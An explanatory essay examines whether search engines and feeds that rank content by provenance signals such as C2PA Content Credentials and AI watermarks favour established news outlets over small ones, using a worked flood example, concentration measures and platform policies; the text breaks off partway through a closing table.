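# Does ranking by content provenance entrench incumbent information sources?

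## What provenance signals are and how a ranking can use them

Content provenance is the record of where a photograph, video, text or other piece of media came from, which tools made it, and what happened to it afterwards. A provenance signal is machine-readable evidence of that history. The most developed form is signed metadata, chiefly Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The C2PA is an industry body whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other main form is the watermark, a hidden pattern in AI output that the holder of a key can detect.

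Search engines and social feeds can read these signals automatically and order or filter content partly by them, which is called provenance-weighted ranking. It might limit the spread of synthetic fakes. It might also favour incumbents, the sources that already have a large audience, an established reputation and money, because they can get credentials sooner and more easily than a small site can. The ranking would entrench incumbents if that advantage lasted and the quality of their current work did not explain it. How likely this is depends heavily on which signal a platform reads and how the platform uses it.

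Suppose a small town floods. A local news site with two reporters publishes photographs of the flood, and a national newspaper sends a photographer and publishes its own. A third site, run by people who have never been near the town, posts pictures from an image generator, including one that shows a collapsed bridge that is still standing. When someone searches for the town's name, the search engine has to rank the three sites.

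### From the shutter to the certificate

The newspaper's photographer carries a camera that supports Content Credentials. Makers including Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell such cameras, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body. When the photographer takes a picture, the camera writes a record that C2PA calls a manifest, commonly known as a Content Credential. The manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the details of the camera. Every manifest needs at least two: a list of actions ("created", "edited", "published") and a hard binding, which ties the record to that one file (C2PA, 2025).

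The hard binding uses a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from the picture's data. Changing one pixel produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera bundles the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key. In the worked example in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the camera then embeds the whole manifest in the JPEG.

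When a picture editor crops and exports the photograph, software that supports the standard records the original as a parent "ingredient", lists the crop as an action, computes a new hash and adds a new signed manifest to the old one. If the editor uses software that doesn't support the standard, the hash no longer matches the file and the camera's manifest fails its check. The record can resume, with a gap, when the file is next edited in supporting software. According to C2PA, whoever signs the new credential then implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop.

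The signature alone shows only that the holder of some private key signed the file, and anyone can generate a private key. C2PA therefore uses certificates, documents in which an authority vouches for the key's holder. Browsers use the same technology to verify websites' identities, but C2PA keeps its own Trust List of approved certificate authorities instead of using the browsers' lists. A checking program follows the certificate back through the chain of issuers and treats the signature as trusted if the chain ends at an authority on the Trust List. Certificates expire, so the signing tool can also send the hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed record of the time. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a program can then confirm years later that the certificate was valid when the file was signed.

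Authorities on the Trust List may issue signing certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, which evaluates whether a product follows the standard and protects its keys. The certificate also records the product's assurance level, a grade for how much scrutiny it passed. Anyone can build on the standard without paying a licence fee or joining C2PA, but a trusted certificate requires evaluation and a legal agreement, according to C2PA's *FAQs*. The programme opened on 4 June 2025. By 14 May 2026, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed, more than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

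A tool that checks a file's credentials can return one of a few results. "Trusted" means that the credential is intact and the signer is on the Trust List. "Valid" means that the credential is intact but the signer may not be on the list. The tool may also find no credentials, either because the file never had any or because they were later removed.

The tool marks the newspaper's photograph as trusted. It finds no credential on the local reporter's photograph, because she took it on an old phone. It also finds none on the fake site's picture. The image generator attached a credential declaring that picture AI-made, but the site's owner posted a screenshot, which doesn't carry the credential. On this evidence, a search engine cannot distinguish the honest local picture from the fake.

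### Who is doing the vouching

The signature on a Content Credential identifies the tool that made or changed the file. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that since version 2.0 of the specification, the core standard has concentrated on "machine" identity, meaning the application, service or device. In Shanley (2026), *Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK*, Eoin Shanley of DigiCert, a certificate authority that sells signing services, writes that the certificate identifies the signing application, not the author, and lists confusion on this point among common misconceptions. The flood photograph's trusted signature might therefore name a camera maker or a software company and not the newspaper.

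The newspaper puts its own name on the picture by adding an identity assertion, an extension from a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group. The assertion works as a second signature inside the manifest, made with the publisher's own certificate. According to slides from LF Decentralized Trust (2025), a Linux Foundation project, the tool can record what it has direct access to, such as the time of capture, the edits and the ingredients, while the named person or organisation can describe who made the content, who appears in it and the context.

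The second certificate needs its own list of trusted parties. IPTC keeps one for news, the Verified News Publishers List. A publisher fills in a questionnaire about its output and its company, and IPTC approves or refuses the application. Approval means that the applicant publishes journalistic news, but IPTC does not judge the quality of that news. The list is one of the standard mechanisms that the working group requires every compliant checking program to support. France Télévisions, which signs its daily news broadcast, is on the list.

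A newsroom can either put its own publishing system through the conformance programme or buy software that has already passed and add its own identity assertion. IPTC recommends the second route, which is also more plausible for a small outlet, whatever it costs. Individuals can use an intermediary called an identity claims aggregator, which the Content Authenticity Initiative describes as drawing on signals such as verified websites, social media accounts, official ID documents and professional accreditations.

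A ranking that uses Content Credentials could therefore be relying on either the fact that vetted software produced the file or the fact that a recognised publisher stands behind it. Google has added credentials to its Pixel phones, so the local reporter could pass a test of the software by switching to one. To pass a test of the publisher, her site would have to apply to IPTC, be accepted, and buy a certificate. The two tests would rank small sites very differently, and people who argue about provenance ranking often don't make clear which one they mean.

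### Origin and integrity, without truth

A trusted credential with an identity assertion establishes where a file came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the picture shows what the caption says. If the newspaper's picture desk mistakenly pulls a photograph of a different flood from the archive, labels it as this week's and signs it, the file will still pass every check. The camera's original manifest might have shown the real date, but earlier manifests can also contain sensitive details, and tools for redacting those are not yet widespread. IPTC therefore currently recommends that publishers strip all the old credentials at publication and sign afresh with only the details they are willing to attest. Readers then have to take the publisher's word for what the picture shows.

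C2PA's own explainer says that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, similarly conclude in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a viewer's trust in content depends on how far they trust the signer.

That dependence is a large part of why people worry about incumbents. A credential lets readers connect content to a publisher's existing reputation, but it can't give the publisher one. In C2PA's own example, if a well-known media publisher signs a picture, people who know the publisher can be sure that the picture came from it. If "a bad or unknown actor" signs one, they may find nothing useful in the credential. Readers outside the local site's county don't know the site, so its credential may not help them either.

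### How a text watermark works

The fake site also uses a language model to write articles about the flood. Copied plain text has no file to carry a manifest, so the main provenance signal here is a watermark. *How Claude's text watermark works*, published in August 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is one clear account of watermarking.

A language model writes one word at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates. When several fit about equally well, as "overcast" and "grey" do after "The weather today was cold and", the choice between them is ordinarily random. Watermarking instead bases the choice on a secret key and the few words that come before. Readers notice nothing, because "overcast" still appears in some sentences and "grey" in others, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices are the ones the key would have produced.

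A simplified version shows why length matters. Suppose that at each free choice two words would do equally well, and the key determines which one is used. Watermarked text matches the key every time, while a person's text matches it about half the time, by luck. The chance of a person matching the key on 20 choices in a row is about one in a million. On five choices it is one in 32, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone. Light editing weakens the watermark but doesn't remove it. If someone rewrites 30 out of 100 free choices, about 85 will still match the key, made up of the 70 untouched choices and about half of the rest. Unmarked text would score around 50 and very rarely above 65. A complete rewrite removes the watermark by bringing the score back to around 50.

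Anthropic's real method, a version of the SynthID-Text technique that Google DeepMind published in 2024, is more elaborate but works in a similar way. A detector estimates the likelihood that Claude was involved in writing a text. It can't prove that a person wrote the text, and it gives no information about other companies' models, which use different keys. Factual passages carry little watermark because they leave few free choices; the date of a flood, for example, has one right answer. A photo caption, which is short and full of names, would give a detector almost no evidence.

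The watermark also cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. If the local reporter asks Claude to fix her punctuation, nearly all the words remain hers and there is little to detect. If she asks it to translate her story for the town's Polish speakers, Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the full watermark is present even though the reporting is still hers. A search engine that took the watermark to mean the story was fake would be wrong.

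Images can carry both kinds of signal. Google's Gemini adds a watermark and a Content Credential to the images it generates. If a file loses its credential, the watermark can help a checking program find it again in an online repository. Claude attaches only a credential to image files. A watermark is useful only to someone with access to the key or a detector, so a search engine that ranked by watermarks would need an arrangement with each AI company. In August, Anthropic was still working out the details of a public detection service.

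### Positive marks and negative marks

The same credential format can record that a camera took something or that a model made it, depending on one field, digitalSourceType. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) lists four things the field can record: a model generated the asset entirely, AI enhanced it, a device captured it, or a human edited it. A ranking can therefore use provenance in two opposite ways.

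A positive mark, such as the newspaper's camera credential or the publisher's identity assertion, identifies content as authentic. Government bodies are starting to use these marks too, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, from October 2026, describes a UK government trial. The source has to do the work of producing a positive mark. The newspaper has to use cameras and software that support the mark, hold a certificate, and stop its own website from stripping the metadata. A source that does none of this has no mark, however honest it is.

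A negative mark identifies AI output, and the AI company is responsible for applying it. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required AI providers serving its market to mark the content their systems generate. Around 190 signatories have joined the EU's code of practice on marking, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* records that the company signed as a provider of both models and systems. The local news site doesn't have to do anything. Its photographs carry no negative mark because no image generator made them, and under this system authentic pictures are supposed to be unmarked.

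A ranking that relies on positive marks wrongly penalizes honest sources who have not signed their content. If it relies on negative marks instead, its mistakes are mostly fakes it fails to catch because their makers used an unmarked generator or removed the mark. Most of the dispute about entrenchment concerns the first kind of mistake.

Negative signals can also burden genuine content, as the translated flood story shows, and photographs raise a similar difficulty. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) gives separate values to pure AI output and to existing images that a generative model has augmented, corrected or enhanced. A real photograph of the flood that software has sharpened with such a model belongs in the enhanced group. A platform that treated every AI value alike would treat the sharpened photograph the same way as the invented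 bridge. The format allows finer distinctions, and a credential can even record which region of an image the AI changed, but the platform has to choose to use this information.

### Boost, demotion, filter and label

Provenance can enter a ranking in three ways. A boost raises items that carry a given mark, a demotion lowers items that carry or lack one, and an eligibility filter decides which items can be ranked at all. A label gives the reader information without changing the order. Examples include LinkedIn's "cr" pin on images with valid credentials and TikTok's tags on uploads whose metadata identifies them as AI-generated.

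Suppose the search engine scores the three flood pages on everything except provenance. The local site gets 0.80 because its pictures are closest to the scene, the fake site gets 0.75 because the collapsed bridge it shows is dramatic, and the newspaper gets 0.70. Only the newspaper has a trusted credential showing that a camera took its pictures.

| What the search engine does | Resulting order |
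|---|---|
| Shows labels only | Local site 0.80, fake site 0.75, newspaper 0.70 |
| Adds 0.15 for a trusted camera credential | Newspaper 0.85, local site 0.80, fake site 0.75 |
| Subtracts 0.30 for an AI mark, and the fake site has left the mark on | Local site 0.80, newspaper 0.70, fake site 0.45 |
| Subtracts 0.30 for an AI mark, and the fake site has removed it | Local site 0.80, fake site 0.75, newspaper 0.70 |
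| Admits only pages with a trusted camera credential | Newspaper alone |

The boost moves the newspaper above the fake, as its supporters want, but also above the local site, whose pictures were better. The local site is still one place above the fake. The demotion harms no honest site in this example, but it works only if the fake site's owner makes no effort to evade it. Only the filter removes the fake whatever its owner does, but it also removes the local site.

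The word "camera" in the table matters because image generators from OpenAI, Google and others also attach Content Credentials, and a generator that has passed the conformance programme gets the same "trusted" result as a camera. If the ranking boosted every trusted credential, a fake that still had its credential would rise to 0.90 and appear at the top of the page. The boost has to depend on what the credential declares as well as whether it is valid.

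Adding 0.15 to the score of every signed page produces the same order as subtracting 0.15 from every unsigned one, because a ranking consists only of relative positions. A platform can therefore truthfully say that it never penalises a missing credential while running a boost that has the same effect. The effect on the local site depends on which mark triggers the adjustment and how large the adjustment is. Few people scroll far, so a large enough boost will work much like a filter.

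A provenance label may come to affect ranking even if no one decides to rank by provenance. Many feeds learn from what people click, so if readers prefer labeled pictures, those pictures could rank higher.

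## What it would mean for a ranking to entrench incumbents

When the search engine in the flood example added 0.15 for a trusted camera credential, the national newspaper overtook the local site, although neither had changed a picture. That is a ranking mistake, but it would be entrenchment only if the incumbents' advantage persisted and the quality of their current content didn't account for it. It is much easier to show that readers trust famous names or that a few outlets get most of the visits, but neither finding establishes entrenchment.

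### Standing and reliability

Trust in famous names is a matter of epistemic authority, the standing that leads people, or systems acting for them, to take a source's word. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes believed authority from real authority. On some accounts, a source has authority for a reader if the reader believes it is in a substantially better position to know. Other accounts require the source to actually be in that position, whatever the reader believes. Jäger calls this de facto authority, and calls it "recognized" when the reader correctly believes the source is in that position.

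The local reporters who stood on the riverbank know which streets are under water, but a reader two counties away has never heard of them and so does not recognize them as authorities. Nearly everyone recognizes the newspaper as an authority, even on subjects its staff know little about.

A provenance signal can change a source's standing without changing its reliability. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues report such an increase in trust. The extra trust is deserved only to the extent that it comes from ruling out impostors.

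One condition in the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's account of authority is content-independence, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* explains: if the authority had believed something else, I would have had reason to believe that instead. A reader who treats the newspaper this way will accept the archive photograph of the wrong flood as readily as the right one. Likewise, a ranking boost for the newspaper's identity assertion adds the same amount to whatever the newspaper signs.

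### Measuring concentration

Concentration describes how unequally sources share attention, citations or money at a given moment. There are three common measures. The top-k share is the combined share of the k largest sources. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) squares each source's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

It runs from near 0, when many small sources split the field, to 10,000, when one source has everything. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized sources that would produce the same figure. The Gini coefficient compares every source with every other:

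G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs) ÷ (2 × n² × average x)

Here x is a source's number of visits or citations and n is the number of sources. A value of 0 means that every source gets the same number, and values near 1 mean that very few sources get almost all of them. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, from 2025, applies the same formula to the news sites that AI search engines cite.

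In this invented example, five sites share all the visits from searches about the flood, before and after a boost for credentials.

| | Before the boost | After the boost |
|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 30% | 45% |
| National broadcaster | 25% | 30% |
| Local site | 20% | 10% |
| Neighbouring town's paper | 15% | 10% |
| Residents' blog | 10% | 5% |
| Top-2 share | 55% | 75% |
| HHI | 2,250 | 3,150 |
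| Equal-sized equivalent | 4.4 sites | 3.2 sites |
| Gini | 0.20 | 0.40 |

All the measures rise, but their levels need careful interpretation. American regulators treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page. Five sites with exactly 20% each would already score 2,000, so the threshold is of little use for a search that only five sites can answer. The Gini depends on which sites are counted. Adding five sites that nobody visits to the "before" column leaves the HHI at 2,250 but raises the Gini from 0.20 to 0.60.

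The measures can also rank real systems differently. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, found that Perplexity's 25 most-cited sites took 31.6% of its citations, against 29.9% for ChatGPT, but that ChatGPT had the higher Gini coefficient, 0.648 against 0.563. Which engine concentrates attention more therefore depends on whether you look at the top sites or the whole distribution.

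Counting outlets is a poor substitute for any of these. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) estimated concentration in 77 countries by grouping news sites under their owners and weighting them by traffic. Britain has 215 identified owners and an HHI of 1,877, while Türkiye has only 26 owners and a lower HHI of 1,360. The BBC's 40% share accounts for 1,600 of Britain's points.

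Carragher also found that citations from five AI systems were 1.23 to 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic to the same outlets, based on the median country for each system. Some of that may be unavoidable, since an AI answer cites only a few sources. Still, the finding suggests that moving from lists of links to AI answers could concentrate attention whether or not anyone ranks by provenance, which makes the effect of provenance harder to isolate.

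Entrenchment happens over time, but none of these measures tracks change over time. *Dynamics of ranking* (Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues, 2021) offers a simple one that does. Rank turnover is the number of different names that have ever appeared in a list, divided by the length of the list. Suppose we record a search engine's top ten local news sites every month for a year, which gives 13 lists. If 22 different sites appear, turnover rises from 1 to 2.2, or by 0.1 a month, which is an average of one new site a month. If the same ten sites appear every time, turnover stays at 1 and the list is closed.

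The team applied this to 30 rankings, from universities to English words, and five were completely closed. In most of the others the top places hardly changed, even when many newcomers entered lower down. A model in which items jump or drop out at random reproduced these patterns. So seeing the same three outlets always lead is weak evidence of entrenchment, because the top of most rankings is stable. How newcomers fare further down is more informative.

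### Paying whoever published first

*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research working paper from October 2026, shows how these measures behave when a rule changes. It examines how an AI company should divide money among the publishers whose reporting its answers use. One of its payment rules is called "Provenance", which here means who published a fact first. The paper studies payment, not ranking, and does not involve Content Credentials or watermarks.

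The study used 1,994 queries about the war between Iran and the US, which people typed into a major search engine during one hour on 28 June 2026. The search engine returned 7,553 pages from 1,375 publishers. A language model broke each article into single facts and comments, then merged the ones that matched, so each fact had one entry listing every publisher that carried it and when. The system answered 1,974 of the queries with at least one cited entry. Cited entries listed an average of 22.4 publishers.

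Each answer is worth one unit of money, divided equally among the entries it cites. An equal split shares an entry's part among all the publishers that carried it, while the first-publisher rule gives the whole part to the earliest. An answer about the flood might cite two entries, one for the river's height and one for the evacuation order. The local site reported the height first, and the newspaper and the broadcaster repeated it. The newspaper reported the order first, and the broadcaster repeated it. Under the equal split, the local site gets 17% and the other two get 42% each. Under the first-publisher rule, the local site and the newspaper get 50% each and the broadcaster gets nothing.

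In that example the rule that rewards originality triples the small site's income. On the real data it mostly went the other way.

| | Equal split | First publisher only |
|---|---|---|
| Share going to the top 50 publishers | 50.1% | 68.5% |
| Gini coefficient of payments | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Contributing publishers paid nothing | 0% | 34.6% |
| Share going to established newsrooms | 41.9% | 46.3–49.6% |

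The first three rows cover the 1,103 publishers that carried at least one cited fact or comment. The "established newsrooms" are 137 outlets that the team judged, before running any payment rule, to have substantial reporting operations. They gained because they were disproportionately often the first to publish. One large outlet rose from 29th place to 3rd because many others had copied its facts, which had diluted its reward under the equal split.

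The Gini coefficient rose a lot under a rule designed to reward original reporting. Whether this concentration is also entrenchment depends on whether the sources that were first had done the reporting. Mobius and his co-authors note that they observe who filed first, which isn't the same as who found out first. The timestamps are also poor. Only a third of the established newsrooms' pages carried an exact time, and one specialist information site rose from 95th to 4th, apparently because its recorded times sorted early. The data also come from a single, unusually heavily covered news story. The lesson for ranking is therefore fairly narrow. A rule that looks neutral, or even friendly to small originators, can still send more to the largest sources, and the rise in concentration doesn't show whether they earned it.

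### Telling a deserved lead from a protected one

If the newspaper takes 60% of the visits in the week of the flood, and a regional radio station takes 60% a month later during a wildfire in its area, the HHI is above 3,600 both times, which is very high. But nobody is entrenched, because the field is contestable. The leader changes with the quality of the coverage, and a newcomer with good pictures could be next. Incumbents can also be entrenched in a field that isn't concentrated. Ten sites with 10% each have an HHI of only 1,000, but they are well protected if no eleventh site can break in, however good it is.

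A harder case is an incumbent that leads because it is more accurate. Suppose the newspaper has a desk that checks pictures before publication and rarely gets one wrong. It could top every flood search for ten years, so that concentration is high and turnover is low, and still not be entrenched. No measure of attention can distinguish this newspaper from one that keeps its place because of its name. Telling them apart requires a separate measure of quality, such as error rates, and ideally some evidence that the newspaper would lose its place if it got worse.

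The clearest sign that a ranking protects incumbents is a small source losing rank while everyone's content stays the same. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) tested this idea, which they call "equal rank at equal content", in *The Popular Get More Popular*. Four AI models ranked five product pages in response to a shopper's question. The researchers changed only the brand name, product name and similar identifiers on one page. Its average rank, where 1 is best, fell from 3.21 under its real brand to 3.65 under an invented one. Rewriting the same facts in a more persuasive style changed its average rank by only about 0.02 places.

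The penalty seems to fall more on unknown brands than on less popular ones. A less popular real brand still ranked 0.19 places above the invented one, while a more popular real brand did not do significantly better than a less popular one. The test used products on the Italian market, though the researchers point out that it would also work for news outlets. A name can also be evidence of quality, since a real company is more likely than an unheard-of one to honour a refund. So failing this test shows that the name affects the rank, but a further argument is needed to show that it shouldn't.

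The equivalent test for provenance is to move the trusted credential from the newspaper's flood pictures to the local site's and run the ranking again. If the order changes, the credential affects the ranking. To establish entrenchment, you would also have to show that the credential is a poor guide to quality and that its effect lasts.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that provenance-weighted ranking entrenches incumbents needs all of the following:

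1. Platforms give provenance signals enough weight to change what people see.
2. Small and anonymous sources get credentials less often than the quality of their work warrants.
3. Lost visibility feeds back into fewer resources and less standing.
4. The gains that newcomers draw from certification do not offset this.

Even if nobody intends it, premises 1 and 2 together produce unfair rankings, premise 3 makes the unfairness last, and premise 4 makes it a net loss for newcomers.

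How much weight provenance needs to change a ranking depends on how close the competing pages are. The local site led the newspaper by 0.10, so the newspaper would have needed a boost of more than 0.10 to rank first. Pages about the same event are often nearly equal on everything else, so even a modest boost could decide their order. In its own assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) lists creators feeling obliged to use credentials "for better algorithmic ranking on social media sites", at the expense of people without access to the tools.

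**Access.** A gap between large and small sources in how many hold credentials does not establish premise 2. Suppose 9 of 10 large outlets and 50 of 100 small sites are reliable, and credentials go to 9 large outlets and 10 small sites, all of them reliable. Every reliable large outlet then has a credential, but only one in five reliable small sites does, so a ranking boost for credentials would wrongly leave out 40 small sites. If only those 10 small sites were reliable, the same credentials would match reliability exactly. People who cite the raw gap as proof of bias, or defend it as a reflection of quality, skip this comparison among reliable sources.

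C2PA's assessment predicts the damaging version, in which smaller and community publishers are unable to provide credentials, leading to a "de facto two tier trust system in public perception". It rates this harm "high" on every scale it uses. This is a forecast by people who should know the system well, but it predates the conformance programme, so it can't show how large the gap is now.

Anonymous sources have a different problem from poor ones. The assessment's example is a human rights activist whose picture metadata reveals a location. Such an activist may own a suitable camera and still have good reasons to publish without a credential. Neither problem arises if a platform only demotes content with an AI mark.

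**Feedback.** The idea that ranking can feed on itself is older than provenance signals. Pandey, Roy and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, used "entrenchment effect" for what happens when a search engine ranks pages by popularity. In their model a page's popularity is the fraction of users who know about it multiplied by its quality:

popularity = awareness × quality

A new page with a quality of 0.9 that 1% of users have seen has a popularity of 0.009. An old page with a quality of 0.4 that 80% have seen has a popularity of 0.32, so it ranks far above the new one. People mostly click on the top results, so few of them ever discover the better page. Junghoo Cho and Sourashis Roy found in a simulation that, as a result, a good page could take more than 60 times as long to become widely known as it would if people explored the web only by following links.

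Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006), in *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, compared visits with incoming links for 28,164 websites. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, though it should have grown faster if search simply amplified popularity. They argue that this is because most searches match only a small set of pages, so an obscure site can come near the top for a specific query. A site whose readers search for the name of one small town should benefit from this.

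I wouldn't rely too heavily on this evidence here, though, because a credential boost also works within a short list of results. The flood search was very specific, and the local site still lost first place. The data are also twenty years old and predate AI answers.

The financial part of the loop is simpler. News has high fixed costs and low marginal ones, which is why, as Carragher notes, falling revenue favours scale. A reporter costs the same whether 1,000 or 100,000 people read the story. If the local site loses half its visits and the advertising revenue they bring, it may have to lay off one of its two reporters.

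This makes entrenchment hard to measure. With one reporter, the site's coverage really does get worse, so two years later its low rank matches its quality, and a test of current content alone finds nothing wrong. The unfairness is in how the site got there. To detect it, a researcher has to follow sources from before the boost began, or compare similar sites that did and didn't have credentials at the start.

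Certification could offset some entrenchment by helping newcomers more than anyone. Readers already trust the newspaper, but the local site still has to earn their trust. If a credential could move an unknown outlet into the "known" group, the results of Monaco and colleagues suggest that this step might help it more than any later growth in fame. However, a ranking system may give an unfamiliar signer's name as little weight as readers do.

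*Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (Zhu, Xie and Cheung, 2025) models creators who compete for a fixed pool of rewards that a platform hands out by rank. Under fairly mild conditions, a newcomer with the same costs as the established creators can't expect a profit. This barrier appears even though the model includes no credentials, so the difficulty new sites face is not in itself evidence against provenance ranking. The relevant measure is how much the credential adds to that difficulty.

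Their model also gives some support for an entry requirement. If the platform charges a fee to take part and puts the money back into the rewards, overall quality can rise, because the fee deters people who produce low-effort content. A signing certificate also costs money, but that money goes to a certificate authority or a software company. The local site would therefore pay the fee without getting the larger rewards that were supposed to make it worthwhile.

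## Where platforms already rank by provenance or by the standing of the source

The case for entrenchment assumes that platforms give provenance signals enough weight to change what people see. Judging by the large platforms' published rules, they mostly don't yet do this with signed credentials. They do it to some extent with signals that identify AI output, since several feeds now limit how far AI-made posts travel. Search engines and feeds have clearly favoured sources with good reputations for years, and most of the evidence about who loses comes from that much older practice.

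### What Google does with credentials and watermarks

Google has built ways to check provenance rather than a ranking based on it, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee, makes phones that sign their pictures and runs the biggest search engine. Richardson (2024) announced in *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA* that Google's "About this image" panel would show whether an image's credential recorded AI creation or editing.

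In May 2026 Google added checks for SynthID, its own watermark, to Search. Users can ask "Is this made with AI?" about a picture through Lens, Circle to Search or AI Mode, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search*. Google began checking Content Credentials in the Gemini app at the same time, with Search and Chrome to follow. The Gemini app already had the watermark check, which lets users upload an image and ask about it, according to Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. People had used that check 50 million times by May, according to Tarre (2026) in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*.

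All of these checks come after the ranking. If the picture of the collapsed bridge is at the top of the flood results, a suspicious reader can circle it and ask about it, but the answer doesn't change the picture's position, and readers who aren't suspicious will never see the answer.

The Trust List already affects these displays. According to its documentation on image metadata, Google may show C2PA information if the signing tool uses version 2.1 of the standard or later and holds a certificate from an authority on the Trust List. The local reporter's old phone meets neither condition, so Google shows no such information with her picture. The documentation covers only what Google displays about an image, such as a badge for pictures that people can license, and contains nothing about ranking signed images higher.

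In its advice on AI content, Google similarly tells site owners to focus on accuracy, quality and relevance, and warns that generating many pages without adding value for users may break its spam policy. That rule concerns what the pages offer, so a site could break it even if none of its content is watermarked. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Gary Illyes of Google whether a site with sound text and entirely AI-generated pictures would be penalized. He said no, and that such images have no direct effect on search ranking, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI-Generated Images Will Not Cause Ranking Penalty*.

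Search-marketing pages sometimes call C2PA a ranking factor, but none of these Google documents supports that. Google keeps many of its signals private, so a small hidden boost is possible. But it has announced minor signals when it wanted sites to change their behaviour, as with HTTPS in 2014, and a secret boost would give publishers no reason to start signing.

Google attaches consequences to provenance in shopping and advertising. Its *Preserving metadata tags for AI-generated images in Merchant Center* (2024) requires sellers to keep the tags that mark product images as AI-generated. Richardson wrote that the company's ad systems would use C2PA signals to inform how they enforce "key policies". People who use AI generators have to do the work of complying with these rules.

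Ranking by watermark is now technically easy for some companies. Along with the May checks, Google launched a detection service for businesses, with "sorting feeds" among the suggested uses. The first partners were Shutterstock, Snap, Avid, Fox Sports and Canva. In October, Google opened a more limited tool, SynthID Detector, to the public. It covers watermarks from four companies and bars bulk queries, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. A local reporter can use it to check the bridge picture before writing about it, but a small rival search engine couldn't run its index through it.

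### Feeds that limit AI-made posts

Three social platforms went further in 2026 and reduced the reach of some AI content. They identify it in different ways.

LinkedIn mostly uses a classifier, a program that judges the post itself. According to Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop*, the company leaves suspected "AI slop" online but reduces its reach, often showing it only to the author's first-degree contacts. The target is generic or mass-produced material, and using AI to tidy up a post is supposed to be fine. In July LinkedIn also gave members a "seems like AI slop" button. *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this followed billions of blocked attempts at automated comments. Members clicked the button more than a million times in two weeks.

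*Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's chief product officer, also announced that views of posts the company classed as slop had fallen by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. So the rule changes what people see. But the figure doesn't show whether the rule affects the right posts, because, as TechSpot pointed out, it counts only posts that LinkedIn had already classed as slop.

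LinkedIn says its system correctly tagged generic content 94% of the time in early tests. The Decoder's *LinkedIn's war on AI slop is not just a policy update* noted that nobody outside the company knows how often it flags legitimate posts. The share of flagged posts that are legitimate depends heavily on how common generic posts are. Suppose the classifier is right 94% of the time about both kinds of post, which LinkedIn has not claimed. If 400 of every 1,000 posts are generic, it catches 376 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the 600 legitimate ones, so about 9% of flagged posts are legitimate. If only 100 are generic, it catches 94 and wrongly flags 54, so more than a third of flagged posts are legitimate. The AI-detection firm Pangram judged over 40% of LinkedIn's long posts to be wholly AI-generated, which would put the site nearer the first case, though a post can be AI-written without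 being generic.

Snapchat has the strictest rule. Snap's *Rewarding Authentic Creativity on Spotlight* (31 July 2026) made wholly AI-generated videos ineligible for recommendation on Spotlight, the app's public video feed, starting that month. The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight* explains that people can still upload such videos, but Snapchat will show them only to people who already follow the creator. In the terms used earlier, this is an eligibility filter with a negative trigger. Snap defines the trigger by how the video was made, and it could identify such videos with watermarks, credentials, a classifier or all three. Snap is one of the first partners for Google's detection service, so it doesn't have to rely on guesswork.

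Snap's rule also has an exception for videos that people enhance with Snap's own AI tools, which remain eligible but carry a label. There may be a decent reason for this, since Snap knows exactly what its own tools did to a clip. But the exception benefits Snap, because creators who use its editor have a clearer route to an audience than those who use a competitor's.

Instagram relies on self-disclosure. Accounts built around an AI-generated person must use an "AI-generated profile" label, and those that don't may lose reach, according to Engadget's *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*. Owners can appeal if they think Instagram has made a mistake. Instagram still has to find the accounts that haven't disclosed, so it must also use some form of detection or reporting. The rule doesn't demote labelled AI personas, and it doesn't cover AI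 pictures posted by ordinary accounts.

Other platforms have explicitly separated AI disclosure from ranking. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026), YouTube has told creators that disclosing AI use does not limit a video's audience or its ability to earn money, and Spotify has told musicians that it does not rank them lower for responsible disclosure. This policy makes sense because fewer people would disclose AI use if doing so reduced their reach.

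| Platform | What triggers the rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | Signed credential or SynthID watermark | Information for a user who looks for it |
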